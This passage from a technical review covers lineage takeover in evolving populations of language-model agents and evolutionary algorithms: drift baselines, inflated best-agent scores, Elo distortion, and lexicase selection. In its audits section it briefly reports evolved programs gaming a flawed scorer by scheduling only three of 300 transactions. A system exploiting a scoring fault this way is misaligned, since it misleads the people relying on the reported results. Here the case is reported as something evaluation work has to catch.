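Hitchhiking is an unlikely explanation for the fall in accuracy in the token market, which charged only for tokens. If accuracy depended on which founder won, it would probably have risen in some of the ten runs, but it rose in none. Pilgrim and colleagues also found a correlation between accuracy and token use of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, and of 0.78 within the neutral version, where neither trait affected survival. Pressure for short answers therefore tends to reduce accuracy in any lineage.

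*Mutation bias* is a tendency of the copying step to push a trait in one direction. In the neutral version of the arithmetic market, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without selection, about half the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. The p-value for the 29-point rise was 0.039 before the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which raises p-values when a study makes many tests, and 0.117 after it, so the rise is not significant. But ten runs are too few to show that there was no bias, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule it out.

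The change may also be partly due to the questions. All the agents in a run answer the same single question each round, so the first and final rounds can differ in difficulty. Comparing the final rounds of different versions avoids this problem, because runs with the same random seed got the same questions. Accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral version (94% against 67%, corrected p = 0.041), but token use was not significantly higher (443 against 383, p = 0.212). Selection therefore explains at least part of the accuracy market's rise in accuracy, but perhaps not its longer answers.

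Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied mutation bias directly in *Mutation Without Variation*. They had a language model alter a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. The programs controlled an agent in a grid world. They counted both distinct programs and distinct "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right. They tried 50 wordings of the instruction to the model, with three starting programs for each.

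The model produced fewer than 20 skeletons in 87% of these 150 chains. A traditional method, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 143 skeletons from the same starting programs. Many of the language-model chains ended up cycling through a few versions.

The strength of the bias was hard to predict. A request for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 skeletons, while a request for "a small mutation" led to 1.7. The number also varied by model, from a single skeleton for Claude Sonnet 4 to 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, although Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and instruction only once in that comparison. They also used one small programming language, so the bias could be weaker in ordinary code or prompts.

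This bias can make unrelated lineages look alike, but when parents are chosen at random it doesn't affect lineage shares, which depend only on which agent copied which. A simple simulation without a language model can therefore serve as the baseline for lineage shares. But a baseline for capability has to use the real model to rewrite the prompts, because rewriting alone may improve or damage them.

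### Running the test

For lineage shares, the test has four steps:

1. Take the number of replacements in each round of each real run, and simulate the same schedule with random departures and random parents. Repeat this thousands of times, which should take a laptop only seconds for a population of 20.
2. Calculate the same index for the real and simulated runs, with the same founders' date and the same definition of the population.
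3. Average the index over the real runs, and compare the result with averages over equally large sets of simulated runs. If b out of m simulated sets are at least as concentrated as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).
4. Report the difference from the baseline with a confidence interval, and show the value for every run.

If the market's rules favour certain agents regardless of merit, the analyst should repeat the simulation with those rules included. Comparing the two results shows how much concentration comes from the rules and how much from differences between agents.

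The dates at which lines of ancestry merge can provide extra evidence. *Random partitions approximating the coalescence of lineages during a selective sweep* notes that, in the Moran model without advantageous mutations, the ancestry of a sample approaches a process in which lines merge two at a time. When a strongly favoured agent takes over, many lines trace back to it within a short period. *A coalescent model for the effect of advantageous mutations* approximates a takeover by tossing a biased coin for each line and merging all the lines that come up heads. This approximation is poor even for populations of 10,000 to 1,000,000, largely because several groups of lines can merge during the same takeover. In small populations with batch replacement, chance also produces some mergers of more than two lines, so the analyst should compare the observed pattern with simulated trees.

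Treating each run as one data point greatly increases the uncertainty in the results. If the 200 agents in the final round of the neutral version were independent, the standard error of their 67% accuracy would be about 3 percentage points. If all the agents within a run gave the same answer, there would be only ten independent results and the standard error would be about 15 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two, but a 29-point rise is much less convincing with ten independent results than with 200.

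When runs in different conditions share a random seed and the same questions, comparing them in pairs can remove some of the noise. Pilgrim and colleagues matched their runs this way but compared conditions with an unpaired test.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. The token market's takeovers are obvious after ten runs. An experiment would need about 25 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one surviving founder, assuming the spread that the Moran model predicts after 48 replacements. If the baseline comes from a simulation, about 12 runs of the real population are enough, because the analyst can make the simulated average as precise as needed.

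## How concentration distorts aggregate scores

Reports on agent populations usually lead with the average score, the best agent's score, population coverage, or a rating from head-to-head contests. Each can be misleading in a different way when a few lineages dominate.

### The mean

The average score can rise without any agent improving if higher-scoring agents replace lower-scoring ones. The average is also less certain than it looks, because related agents aren't independent observations.

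Suppose n agents have scores with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two scores is ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent agents, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent agents that would provide as much information:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty agents with a correlation of ρ = 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent agents. Adding more agents barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

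An analyst can't detect the correlation from a single run, because a good or bad run shifts all its agents' scores together. Suppose the true level of a run varies with a standard deviation of 9 points, and agents within a run vary around that level with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The correlation is the between-run share of the total variance, 81/(81 + 20.25), or 0.8. An analyst with one run of 20 agents would see only the 4.5-point spread and calculate a standard error of 1 point. But the average has a standard error of about 9 points as an estimate of what the method achieves in general. Ten runs would reduce this to about 3.

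The effective sample size is related to the effective number of lineages. If all members of a lineage had the same score and different lineages were independent, the variance of the average would be σ² times the Herfindahl index H, and the effective sample size would be 1/H. A population of 100 agents with one lineage of 50 and five of 10 would then count as about 3.3 independent observations. In practice, agents in the same lineage differ somewhat, which raises the effective sample size, but agents from different lineages often share an underlying model, which lowers it.

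### The best agent

The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, because the top scorer tends to be lucky as well as capable. Suppose 20 equally capable agents each have a 70% chance of solving any task, and a developer tests them on 60 tasks. Each score has a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points, and the highest of 20 independent scores is on average almost 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring agent will therefore appear to solve about 81% of tasks, 11 points above its true rate. With 100 agents, the excess would be about 14 points.

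The developer can correct this by testing the chosen agent again on fresh tasks. Its expected score is then 70%, because the new result played no part in the choice. But if the developer retests the top four agents on 60 fresh tasks each and reports the best of those results, the excess is still about 6 points. The final score has to come from tasks that were not used at any stage of the selection.

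Near-copies reduce one part of this inflation. If the agents' luck has a correlation of 0.8, because relatives tend to succeed on the same tasks, the excess from picking the best of 20 falls from 11 points to about 5. However, a lineage may have come to dominate because those tasks happened to suit it, and then all its members' scores are too high. Rerunning the agents on the same tasks removes only the luck in their answers, so fresh tasks are needed to also remove the luck in which tasks the developer picked. Yan and colleagues did both on SWE-bench Verified, running each selected agent five times on the 60 tasks that had guided its evolution and once on 140 others.

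Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found this inflation in searches for agent scaffolds, the programs that organise a language model's calls. Three automated methods designed scaffolds for questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. The winning scaffolds' accuracy was more than 10% lower on the test questions than on the questions used to select them. The test questions were probably harder, but majority voting, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5%. The winners' accuracy on the original questions was also lower than first reported when Gideoni and colleagues evaluated them ten times instead of three.

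Testing every scaffold thoroughly would be expensive. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to half a point would take more than 60 attempts at each question, over 20 times the usual cost. They recommend an *evaluation cascade*, which gives every candidate a smaller test and then retests only the promising ones on a larger one. If the top 20% are retested, the cascade costs about half as much as giving every candidate the larger test.

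### Population coverage

The *coverage gap* is population coverage minus the score of the best single agent. Two made-up populations illustrate what this measure adds. Each has three agents from three different lineages, and both populations attempt the same 100 tasks.

| | Skills spread over lineages | Skills united in one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved by each agent | 50, 50, 50 | 90, 30, 30 |
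| Mean | 50% | 50% |
| Population coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Best agent | 50% | 90% |
| Coverage gap | 40 points | 0 points |

Both populations have the same mean and coverage, but a takeover would affect the two populations differently. If one lineage replaced the others without changing, coverage in the first population would fall from 90% to 50%. In the second, if the best agent's lineage took over, coverage would stay at 90% and the mean would rise to 90%.

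Coverage matters most when users can recognise a correct answer, for example by running reliable tests on code, or know which agent to send each task to. If they must deploy one agent and can't check its work, the best agent's score matters more. If tasks go to agents at random, the mean score is the performance users can expect. A developer who plans to continue the evolution may value a large gap between coverage and the best agent's score, because it suggests that different agents have skills a later agent could combine.

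Luck also raises coverage. In the earlier example of 20 equal agents with a 70% chance at every task, at least one agent would solve almost every task if their successes were independent. Coverage would be close to 100% while the best agent scored about 81%, a gap of about 19 points even though the agents have identical skills. The gap of nine tasks that Yan and colleagues found may also be partly due to luck, since it compares attempts by many agents with one agent's attempts.

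To find out how much of the gap comes from different skills, the developer can give the best agent as many attempts at each task as the whole population had. If it then solves nearly everything the population solved, the other agents mostly supplied extra attempts. The developer can also recalculate coverage without the largest lineage to see how much the other lineages can do by themselves.

### Relative ratings

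Adding copies of an agent changes the differences between Elo ratings when agents beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but not when a single kind of skill decides every contest.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give an example in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. Elo correctly gives all three the same rating. They then add an exact copy of C. The table shows the Elo ratings that best fit the results if every pair plays equally often and the average stays at 1,000.

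| Agent | Elo, three agents | Elo, with a copy of C | Weight in Nash averaging, with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 910 | 1/3 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,090 | 1/3 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1/6 |
| Copy of C | – | 1,000 | 1/6 |

B gains because it now has two opponents it nearly always beats. The 180-point difference implies that B beats A about 74% of the time, but B loses to A 99% of the time. As C's lineage spreads through an evolving population, B's rating rises in the same way, even though B hasn't changed. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that this can cause problems when Elo guides population-based training, a method that replaces weaker models with altered copies of stronger ones.

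Real agents can form such cycles too. One version of the Go program AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time. The second version beat the program Zen every time, yet Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging* to correct this. Two imaginary players each choose a mixture of agents to compete for them. The method selects a mixture that no other mixture beats on average (a Nash equilibrium). If there are several, it uses the most even one. Each agent's rating is its log-odds of winning (the logarithm of the odds), averaged over that mixture. In the example, C and its copy share C's weight of one third, so every agent still gets a rating of zero.

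Nash averaging can react abruptly to small changes in the data. In another example from the same paper, three agents are tied while one of them gradually improves. At a threshold, that agent suddenly receives all the weight. Another agent's rating, until then equal to the others, drops to 1.5 log-odds units below the leader's, which corresponds to winning about 18% of its contests against the leader. The result also depends on which agents and tasks the analyst includes, and the user cannot set the weights.

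The method can also weight tasks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that an agent's rating may then depend on only a few tasks, even when much more data is available. It adds that ignoring copies of tasks leaves no way to give important tasks more weight. The paper proposes treating evaluation as an election. In the version that *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes, each of 57 Atari games counts as one vote, which ranks all the agents by score.

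Later game-theoretic methods extend Nash averaging to contests with more than two players. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, rated 17 language models on 500 prompts, then added duplicates of prompts on which the top model did badly. After 250 duplicates, the top model's Elo rank had fallen sharply, while under their method it stayed first even with 500. That model also judged every answer, so its first place is weak evidence of quality, but the stability of the ranking doesn't depend on a fair judge. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) gives another method, with ratings that are unique and unaffected by exact copies.

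Agents in an evolving population are more often near-copies than exact copies. Liu and colleagues' guarantee does not hold for near-copies, although they found that the rankings changed only gradually. Where an ancestry log exists, it is simpler to rate one representative of each lineage, or to weight contests so that every lineage counts equally.

Sometimes the copies should count. If 90% of the agents in a market belong to C's lineage, B will win most of its contests there, and a rating that includes all the copies predicts B's success better than one that excludes them. But that rating measures B's performance against the current population, so it may change when the population does.

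Selecting agents by Elo can itself narrow a population's skills. Liu and colleagues simulated developers who kept adding models designed to get the highest rating, using either Elo or game-theoretic ratings. The models increasingly specialised in whichever skill was most common among the prompts when rated by Elo, but kept improving across several skills under the game-theoretic ratings.

### Audits of reported gains

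A high best score doesn't show that evolution produced it, so the natural comparison is independent sampling, in which a language model writes many candidates from the task description alone. Each candidate has no parent and is its own lineage, so the difference in best score between an evolved population and these candidates shows how much inheritance contributed. The comparison is fair only if both methods have the same budget and enough runs.

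Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, note that researchers usually judge a method that evolves programs on one run, or at most three. They ran three such methods 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. On a task of planning data transfers between clouds, EvoX ranked last by the expected result of one run but first by the best of 40. A method with more variable results gains more from extra runs, so a ranking is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs it is based on.

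In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), the same team calculates that one evolved candidate uses between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the model has to read the current program and part of the archive. An independent sample uses only 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of candidates therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

With equal tokens, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and in one of these sampling was slightly ahead. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23% to 28%. The goal of that problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. These margins may be too low, because evolution was still improving at the largest budget compared, while sampling had nearly levelled off. A small percentage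 can also matter in mathematics, where it may separate a known result from a record.

One apparent success came from a fault in the scoring. A program for scheduling 300 transactions got five times the baseline score by scheduling only three of them. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, so the best score and the average of the top programs would both have looked excellent. After the team removed such programs, that method's advantage on the task fell from 406% to 2%. Someone therefore has to inspect what the top programs do.

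*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) finds that the line of descent from the starting program to the final best one is usually short, so most of a run's budget goes to branches that contribute nothing to it. On mathematical problems, a single intermediate program often matched or beat the final best score after its numerical settings were tuned automatically. Much of the late improvement in those runs may therefore not have needed evolution.

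Gideoni and colleagues also compared an evolutionary system, ShinkaEvolve, with simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method $20 per problem. Independent sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. A second baseline, which shows the model a random selection of earlier working programs, did at least as well on six. But they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so these counts could easily change with more runs.

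Other experiments found clear benefits from inheritance. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, compared editing the best candidate so far with starting again from the original each round, under the same limit on evaluations. Editing the best candidate raised accuracy on unseen examples by an average of 24 percentage points across seven tasks. Most of those tasks hid rules that the model had to learn from its mistakes, which favours a method that accumulates changes. On two public benchmarks, the gain was 9 points. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) applies evolution to control programs for mobile networks. Evolution kept improving the programs as each run's budget grew to 64 candidates, while repeated prompting gained little after its first attempts. The comparison matched the number of candidates but not the number of tokens used.

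Adequate controls still seem rare in some fields. Yang and Shi cite an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking. The audit found no comparisons with random search, or with restarts from the original candidate, on an equal budget. It also found no reports of how much results varied between sessions on a sealed test set. *EvoRank* (2026), which evolves programs that rank hotel search results, has better controls. It includes random search on an equal budget, tunes the baseline as thoroughly as the evolved programs, and rescores selected programs on 60,000 unseen queries.

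### Numbers to report with a population score

A headline score is much easier to interpret alongside six other figures. The values here are made up and cover ten runs with 20 agents each.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Mean, with a standard error calculated between runs | 62%, standard error 3 points |
| Effective number of lineages, with the date tracking began and the neutral baseline | 1.8 since the start, against 4.0 from drift |
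| Best agent on fresh tasks, with its original score and the number of candidates | 71%, down from 81% when chosen from 20 |
| Population coverage, with the coverage gap on the same tasks | 90%, a gap of 19 points |
| Coverage by the best agent with as many attempts as the population | 86% |
| Best result from independent sampling with the same number of tokens, on the same fresh tasks | 68% |

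## Evidence from evolutionary algorithms

Evolutionary computation has the clearest measurements of how populations become concentrated in a few lineages, because researchers control the rule for choosing parents and can rerun it thousands of times. That rule largely determines how quickly one lineage takes over, and some rules can prevent a takeover for as long as the weaker lineages are still best at something.

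### How fast the best agent takes over

The most common rule is *tournament selection*, in which each parent is the best of s randomly chosen agents. Larger tournaments select more strongly, as *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) notes, because a mediocre agent is more likely to face a better one.

*Takeover time* is the number of generations that copies of the best agent need to fill the population. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, derive it for tournaments. Let Q be the fraction of the population that is not of the best type. A tournament produces a parent of this kind only if all s entrants are of this kind, which has probability Q^s. Each generation therefore turns Q into Q^s, and after t generations:

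Q(t) = Q(0)^(s^t)

The best agent starts as one among n, so Q(0) is 1 − 1/n. Goldberg and Deb treat the takeover as complete when only one agent of any other type is left, so Q ends at 1/n. Solving for t gives, for large n:

takeover time ≈ (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

For 1,000 agents, the takeover time is about 13 generations with tournaments of two and 4 with tournaments of eight. With tournaments of eight, the expected number of copies of the best agent goes from 1 to 8, 62, 401 and 983 over four generations. Increasing the tournament size from two to four halves the takeover time, but halving it again requires a size of sixteen.

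The formula assumes that copying is exact, with no mutation, and that only one agent has the top score at the start. Rudolph makes the second assumption part of the definition of takeover time. The formula also describes the average case. With tournaments of two, the best agent has about a 13% chance of entering no tournament in the first generation and so leaving no copies. If several founders tie for the top score, their type fills the population in about the predicted time, but one of their lineages then replaces the others only through drift, which can take much longer.

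Mutation keeps producing better agents, and each one can start a new takeover within the lineage that won the previous takeover. Early in a long run, one original founder's share reaches 100% and the others fall to 0%, after which these shares give no further information. An analyst who tracks concentration over a moving window can use the takeover time to guide the choice of window length, since a window many times longer than the takeover time will nearly always show a single dominant lineage.

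Goldberg and Deb also analysed other rules. The table applies their formulas to 1,000 agents, counting 1,000 births as a generation.

| Rule | Generations to takeover |
|---|---|
| Tournaments of two | 13 |
| Tournaments of eight | 4 |
| Random parents, and the worst agent leaves after each birth | 7 |
| Parents chosen by rank, and the worst agent leaves after each birth | 3.5 |
| Chance of being a parent proportional to score, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 6,900 |

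Removing the worst agent after each birth causes a faster takeover than tournaments of two, even if parents are chosen at random. A market that bankrupts its weakest agents could therefore concentrate quickly without anyone deliberately copying the best ones.

Choosing parents in proportion to score is slow in this example because the best two agents differ by only 0.1%. Random drift would usually make the population uniform before selection did. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) reports that when every agent had the same score under this rule, populations of 100, 200 and 400 took an average of 205, 394 and 818 generations to become uniform. At about two generations per agent, a population of 1,000 would take about 2,000 generations.

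Populations of language-model agents are often much smaller. For 20 agents, the tournament formula gives a takeover time of about 6 generations with tournaments of two agents and 2.5 generations with tournaments of five. The token version of the arithmetic market replaced about 48 agents, or 2.4 times its population, and eight of its ten runs ended in takeover. Its rules differed from tournament selection, but this speed is unsurprising under strong selection.

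### Lexicase selection and hyperselection

A tournament compares agents by a single score, usually a total over many tests. *Lexicase selection* uses the tests one at a time. To choose one parent, the program follows these steps:

1. Put the tests in a random order, and treat every agent as a candidate.
2. Keep only the candidates with the best result on the first test.
3. If more than one is left, repeat with the next test.
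4. Stop when one candidate remains. If the tests run out first, pick one of the remaining candidates at random.

The program shuffles the tests again for the next parent. In this made-up example, four agents take three tests, each marked out of ten:

| Agent | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 3 | 14 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 |

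A wins every tournament it enters, but lexicase selection never picks it, because A is not the best on any test. Lexicase instead picks each of the specialists B, C and D as the parent a third of the time.

Now suppose mutation produces an agent E, which scores 10, 10 and 9. E wins whenever test 1 or test 2 comes first, so it immediately receives two-thirds of all parent selections. This is *hyperselection*, in which one individual becomes a parent of a large part of the next generation. Tournaments can't do this because each agent enters too few of them. In a population of 1,000 with tournaments of seven, each agent enters about 0.7% of the tournaments, so even the best agent can expect to win no more than that.

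Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2016), in *The Impact of Hyperselection on Lexicase Selection*, count an individual as hyperselected at the 1%, 5% or 10% level if it receives at least that percentage of the parent selections in a generation. They evolved populations of 1,000 programs for up to 300 generations on nine introductory programming problems, with 100 runs per problem for each selection method. They had occasionally seen one program receive over 90% of the selections and suspected that such events helped lexicase selection find solutions.

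To test this, they built a capped version of lexicase. In each generation, it runs lexicase 2,000 times, ranks the programs by how often lexicase picked them, and then holds tournaments of seven based on that ranking. This version favours the same programs as lexicase but prevents any of them from producing a large part of the next generation.

| | Lexicase | Tournaments of seven | Capped lexicase |
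|---|---|---|---|
| Programs per generation at the 1% level | 0.5 to 13.4 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Programs per generation at the 5% level | 0.02 to 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs per generation at the 10% level | 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Successful runs out of 900 | 296 | 86 | 333 |

On seven of the nine problems, lexicase produced a program hyperselected at the 10% level at least once every 25 generations. The capped version never did, yet its success rate did not differ significantly from that of lexicase on any problem. Hyperselection therefore doesn't explain why lexicase works so well. Hyperselection was more frequent in successful runs, about ten times as frequent at the 10% level on one problem, but that may be because a program close to a solution beats the others on most tests.

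### Why diversity can survive hyperselection

In the example with agent E, D still becomes the parent a third of the time, because it is the best on test 3. Adding copies of E doesn't change this, because the copies get identical results and only divide E's two-thirds among themselves. Under tournament selection, extra copies of E enter more tournaments and leave more descendants, until D's lineage dies out. Lexicase can make a lineage grow suddenly, but the lineage does not take over as long as another one is better on some test. If E had also scored 10 on test 3, it would have received every selection, because it would have tied with one specialist on the first test and beaten it on the next.

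In *Effects of Lexicase and Tournament Selection on Diversity Recovery and Maintenance*, Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2016) compared the two selection methods from identical starting points. They saved twelve populations from earlier runs on two programming problems and continued each one for 20 generations, 100 times with lexicase and 100 times with tournaments of seven. They measured *error diversity*, the percentage of programs in a population with distinct patterns of errors.

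On the problem of replacing spaces with line breaks, lexicase selection kept diversity high in populations that started above 90%, while tournament selection cut it to around 50% within five to ten generations. In populations that started below 15%, lexicase raised median diversity above 50% within eight generations, and tournaments hardly raised it. Diversity recovered more slowly in populations that had just lost at least 25 percentage points. Lexicase regained 15 to 20 points on this problem, while diversity fell further under tournaments in three of the four such populations across both problems.

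But error diversity counts kinds of behaviour, and the 2021 experiments by Hernandez and colleagues found that behavioural diversity often differs from diversity of ancestry. A population could recover all its error diversity and still descend from one hyperselected program, so these results show that lexicase preserves varied skills but don't show that it preserves the lineages of many founders.

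Specialists seem to account for much of lexicase selection's success. *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector, 2019) describes an earlier run in which 45 correct programs appeared in the same generation. All 45 were children of one parent, and both that parent and its own parent were in the worst quarter of their generations by total error. Removing poor performers by total error would have deleted the lineage just before it solved the problem.

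The result of one run could be due to chance, so Helmuth and colleagues tested the idea on eight problems by removing the programs with the worst total error before choosing parents. Lexicase selection then found fewer solutions and kept less diversity. Without this removal step, it chose parents from the worse half of the population 7.9% of the time, compared with 3.3% for tournament selection. A small fraction of unusual parents seems to have had a large effect on lexicase's success and diversity.

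### Fitness sharing, islands and grids

In the simplest form of fitness sharing, agents belong to separate groups, or *niches*, and the program divides each agent's score by the size of its niche. Suppose one approach scores 60 and another scores 40 in a population of 100. If 90 agents use the better approach, each has a shared score of 0.67, while each of the other ten has a shared score of 4 and leaves more descendants. When the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the shared score, the population settles at 60 agents using the better approach and 40 using the other, where every agent has a shared score of 1.

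The drawback in this example is that the average score stays at 52 when it could be 60. The developer also has to decide which agents count as similar. A version called implicit fitness sharing avoids that decision by giving more weight to difficult tests. In earlier work that Helmuth and colleagues summarise, lexicase kept populations more diverse than tournaments did, whether or not the tournaments used implicit sharing.

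Dividing a population into islands, groups that exchange agents only occasionally, doesn't slow takeover within each group. With tournaments of two, takeover takes about eight generations in an island of 50 agents, compared with 13 in a single population of 1,000. However, 20 such islands would keep at least 20 lineages for as long as no agent migrated. After that, the pace of takeover across islands would depend mostly on migration. Drift is also stronger in small groups, so an island is more likely to lose a good agent by chance. Goldberg and Deb think that separate populations can develop different useful components for later agents to combine, but they warn that this fails when the components are hard to cut out and join.

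On a grid, each agent competes only with its neighbours, so a lineage can expand only at its edges. *Centric selection* (2011) measured this expansion on a 64 by 64 grid, using selection alone. At first, the number of new copies of the best agent per generation grew steadily, whereas in a well-mixed population the early growth is exponential. If copies can move only one cell per generation, they need at least 32 generations to fill this grid. A well-mixed population of the same size (4,096) needs about 15 generations with tournaments of two.

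Developers can slow the spread further. In *Centric selection*, raising one parameter weakens selection and lengthens takeover. *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) reports a similar effect, averaged over 1,000 simulations, from a parameter that favours neighbours in some directions over others. At the extreme setting of either parameter, takeover time is undefined. The drawback of slow takeover is that worse agents live longer and use up evaluations that could have gone to the best agent's descendants.

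### Using ancestry when tests are scarce

Lexicase normally requires a result for every agent on every test, which would be expensive for language-model agents. *Down-sampled lexicase* saves money by using a random subset of the tests in each generation. But if the subset omits the only test on which a lineage excels, that lineage may leave no descendants. Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria (2021) found in *An Exploration of Exploration* that lexicase explored more alternatives than tournament selection, and that down-sampling reduced this exploration. *Cohort lexicase* preserved more of it by dividing both agents and tests into groups, so every test is still used in each generation.

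*Phylogeny-informed fitness estimation* uses the family tree to estimate missing test results. If an agent has not taken a test, the method uses the result of its nearest ancestor that did. A second version uses the nearest tested relative of any kind, such as a cousin. Lexicase then chooses parents using the real and estimated results from all the tests.

Lalejini, Moreno and colleagues first tried this on an artificial problem with 100 goals, where each agent can pursue only one, so the number of goals the population achieves directly measures its coverage. They ran each condition ten times with 500 agents for 50,000 generations. Both versions of the method preserved more goals than down-sampling alone when the subset contained 5%, 10% or 50% of the tests, and at 50% both matched full testing. At 1%, using ancestors' results did not produce a statistically significant improvement over down-sampling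 alone.

On real programming problems, estimation led to significantly more solutions in nine of 32 comparisons and fewer in three, and made no detectable difference in the other 20. The comparisons covered four problems, two ways of sampling tests and four sample sizes, with 30 runs per condition. On a problem of finding the median of three numbers, using cohorts and 1% of the tests, the number of successful runs rose from 0 to 22 with estimates from ancestors' results and to 27 with estimates from relatives' results. On the "Fizz Buzz" problem, which asks for different words depending on what a number is divisible by, successful runs fell from 20 to 2 with 5% down-sampling.

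An inherited result is wrong whenever mutation has changed the relevant ability. The first agent to solve a test may inherit its parent's failing mark, which hides the improvement that selection should reward. This could explain some of the failures, although the study doesn't establish the cause. The problem might be worse when a language model rewrites a whole prompt, because one rewrite can change results on many tests. Before relying on the method, a developer could compare parents' and children's results on the same tests to see how often they agree.

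### Is takeover a failure?

Takeover could simply mean that the algorithm has done its job, since an optimizer is supposed to converge. This interpretation is reasonable if the population has already found a good enough solution and the task won't change, because the alternatives then have no further use.

Takeover before that point is riskier, because an early lead may be a poor guide to which lineage would eventually do best. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (2021) studies takeover on a problem called TwoMax, where each agent is a string of zeros and ones and its score is the number of zeros or the number of ones, whichever is larger. The population can therefore climb towards either of two peaks. The paper proves that if the best string is far enough ahead of the second best, its branch almost certainly takes over, using family trees to show that descendants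 of the other strings can't catch up. When agents are born one at a time, the number of births needed for takeover depends mainly on the population's size, while the number needed to reach a peak grows with the length of the strings. With long strings, one branch can therefore die out long before the population reaches a peak. The two peaks are equally high, so this does no harm if the aim is to reach either one, but if the abandoned peak were higher, the population would probably never reach it.

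Mutation can sometimes restore lost diversity, as it did in nearly uniform populations under lexicase selection. Goldberg and Deb note that this works for small losses, but that the wait grows exponentially with the number of missing components that must appear together. They suggest takeover time as a rough guide to how long an algorithm can run before mutation becomes its main source of new solutions.

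More diversity does not always bring better results. *Down-Sampled Epsilon-Lexicase Selection for Real-World Symbolic Regression Problems* (Geiger, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) compares a version of lexicase with and without down-sampling. This version accepts any candidate whose error is close to the best, and the study used it to evolve formulas for six real datasets, including house prices and yacht performance. Down-sampling increased hyperselection and reduced diversity, yet improved the solutions by up to 85%. On one dataset, using 10% of the tests left the population less diverse than using 30%, but lowered the median error from 6.2 to 4.1.

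This doesn't show that concentration itself helped. All the methods had the same evaluation budget, so using 10% of the tests allowed 500 generations, compared with 167 for 30% and 50 for full testing. The extra generations may have more than made up for the lost diversity. Separating the two effects would require runs with equal numbers of generations as well as runs with equal budgets.

A developer can use a population's ancestry log to check whether one lineage took over before the best score stopped rising. If it did, the developer can remove the winning lineage from a population saved just before the takeover and continue the run from there several times. If the remaining lineages regularly reach higher scores than the winner did with the same budget, the takeover happened too early.

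## Evidence from multi-agent learning

In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, an agent changes only when the program copies it. In multi-agent learning, agents also improve through training between copies, and their success often depends on which other agents are present. These differences make one lineage's takeover of the population weaker evidence about which agents improved, and they sometimes let several lineages persist.

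### Population-based training

*Population-based training* (PBT) trains several neural networks side by side and regularly overwrites weak ones with copies of strong ones. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, developed it to tune *hyperparameters*, the settings that control training, such as how far each update moves a network's weights. In a typical version for agents that learn from rewards, a round works like this:

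1. Each agent trains by itself for a set number of steps.
2. The program ranks the agents by recent reward.
3. Each agent in the bottom 20% takes the weights and hyperparameters of a random agent from the top 20%.
4. The program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continues.

Jaderberg and colleagues drew complete family trees for two populations. One learned to play an Atari game, and the other consisted of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. In both trees, all the final agents descended from a single initial agent. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute this partly to the greedy copying in population-based training. Each copy has only one parent, so the number of founders with living descendants can fall but never rise.

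Drift alone could easily have produced the same result in the image population, which had 45 members and about 200 rounds, with up to nine replacements in each. If the rankings were random, each of the nine new agents in a round would form a pair with its parent, and on average four more pairs would form because two new agents had the same parent. So 13 of the 990 possible pairs would merge per round. Takeover would then take about 150 rounds on average, and about 80% of runs would reach it within the 200 rounds. The tree is therefore little evidence that the winning founder was better than the others.

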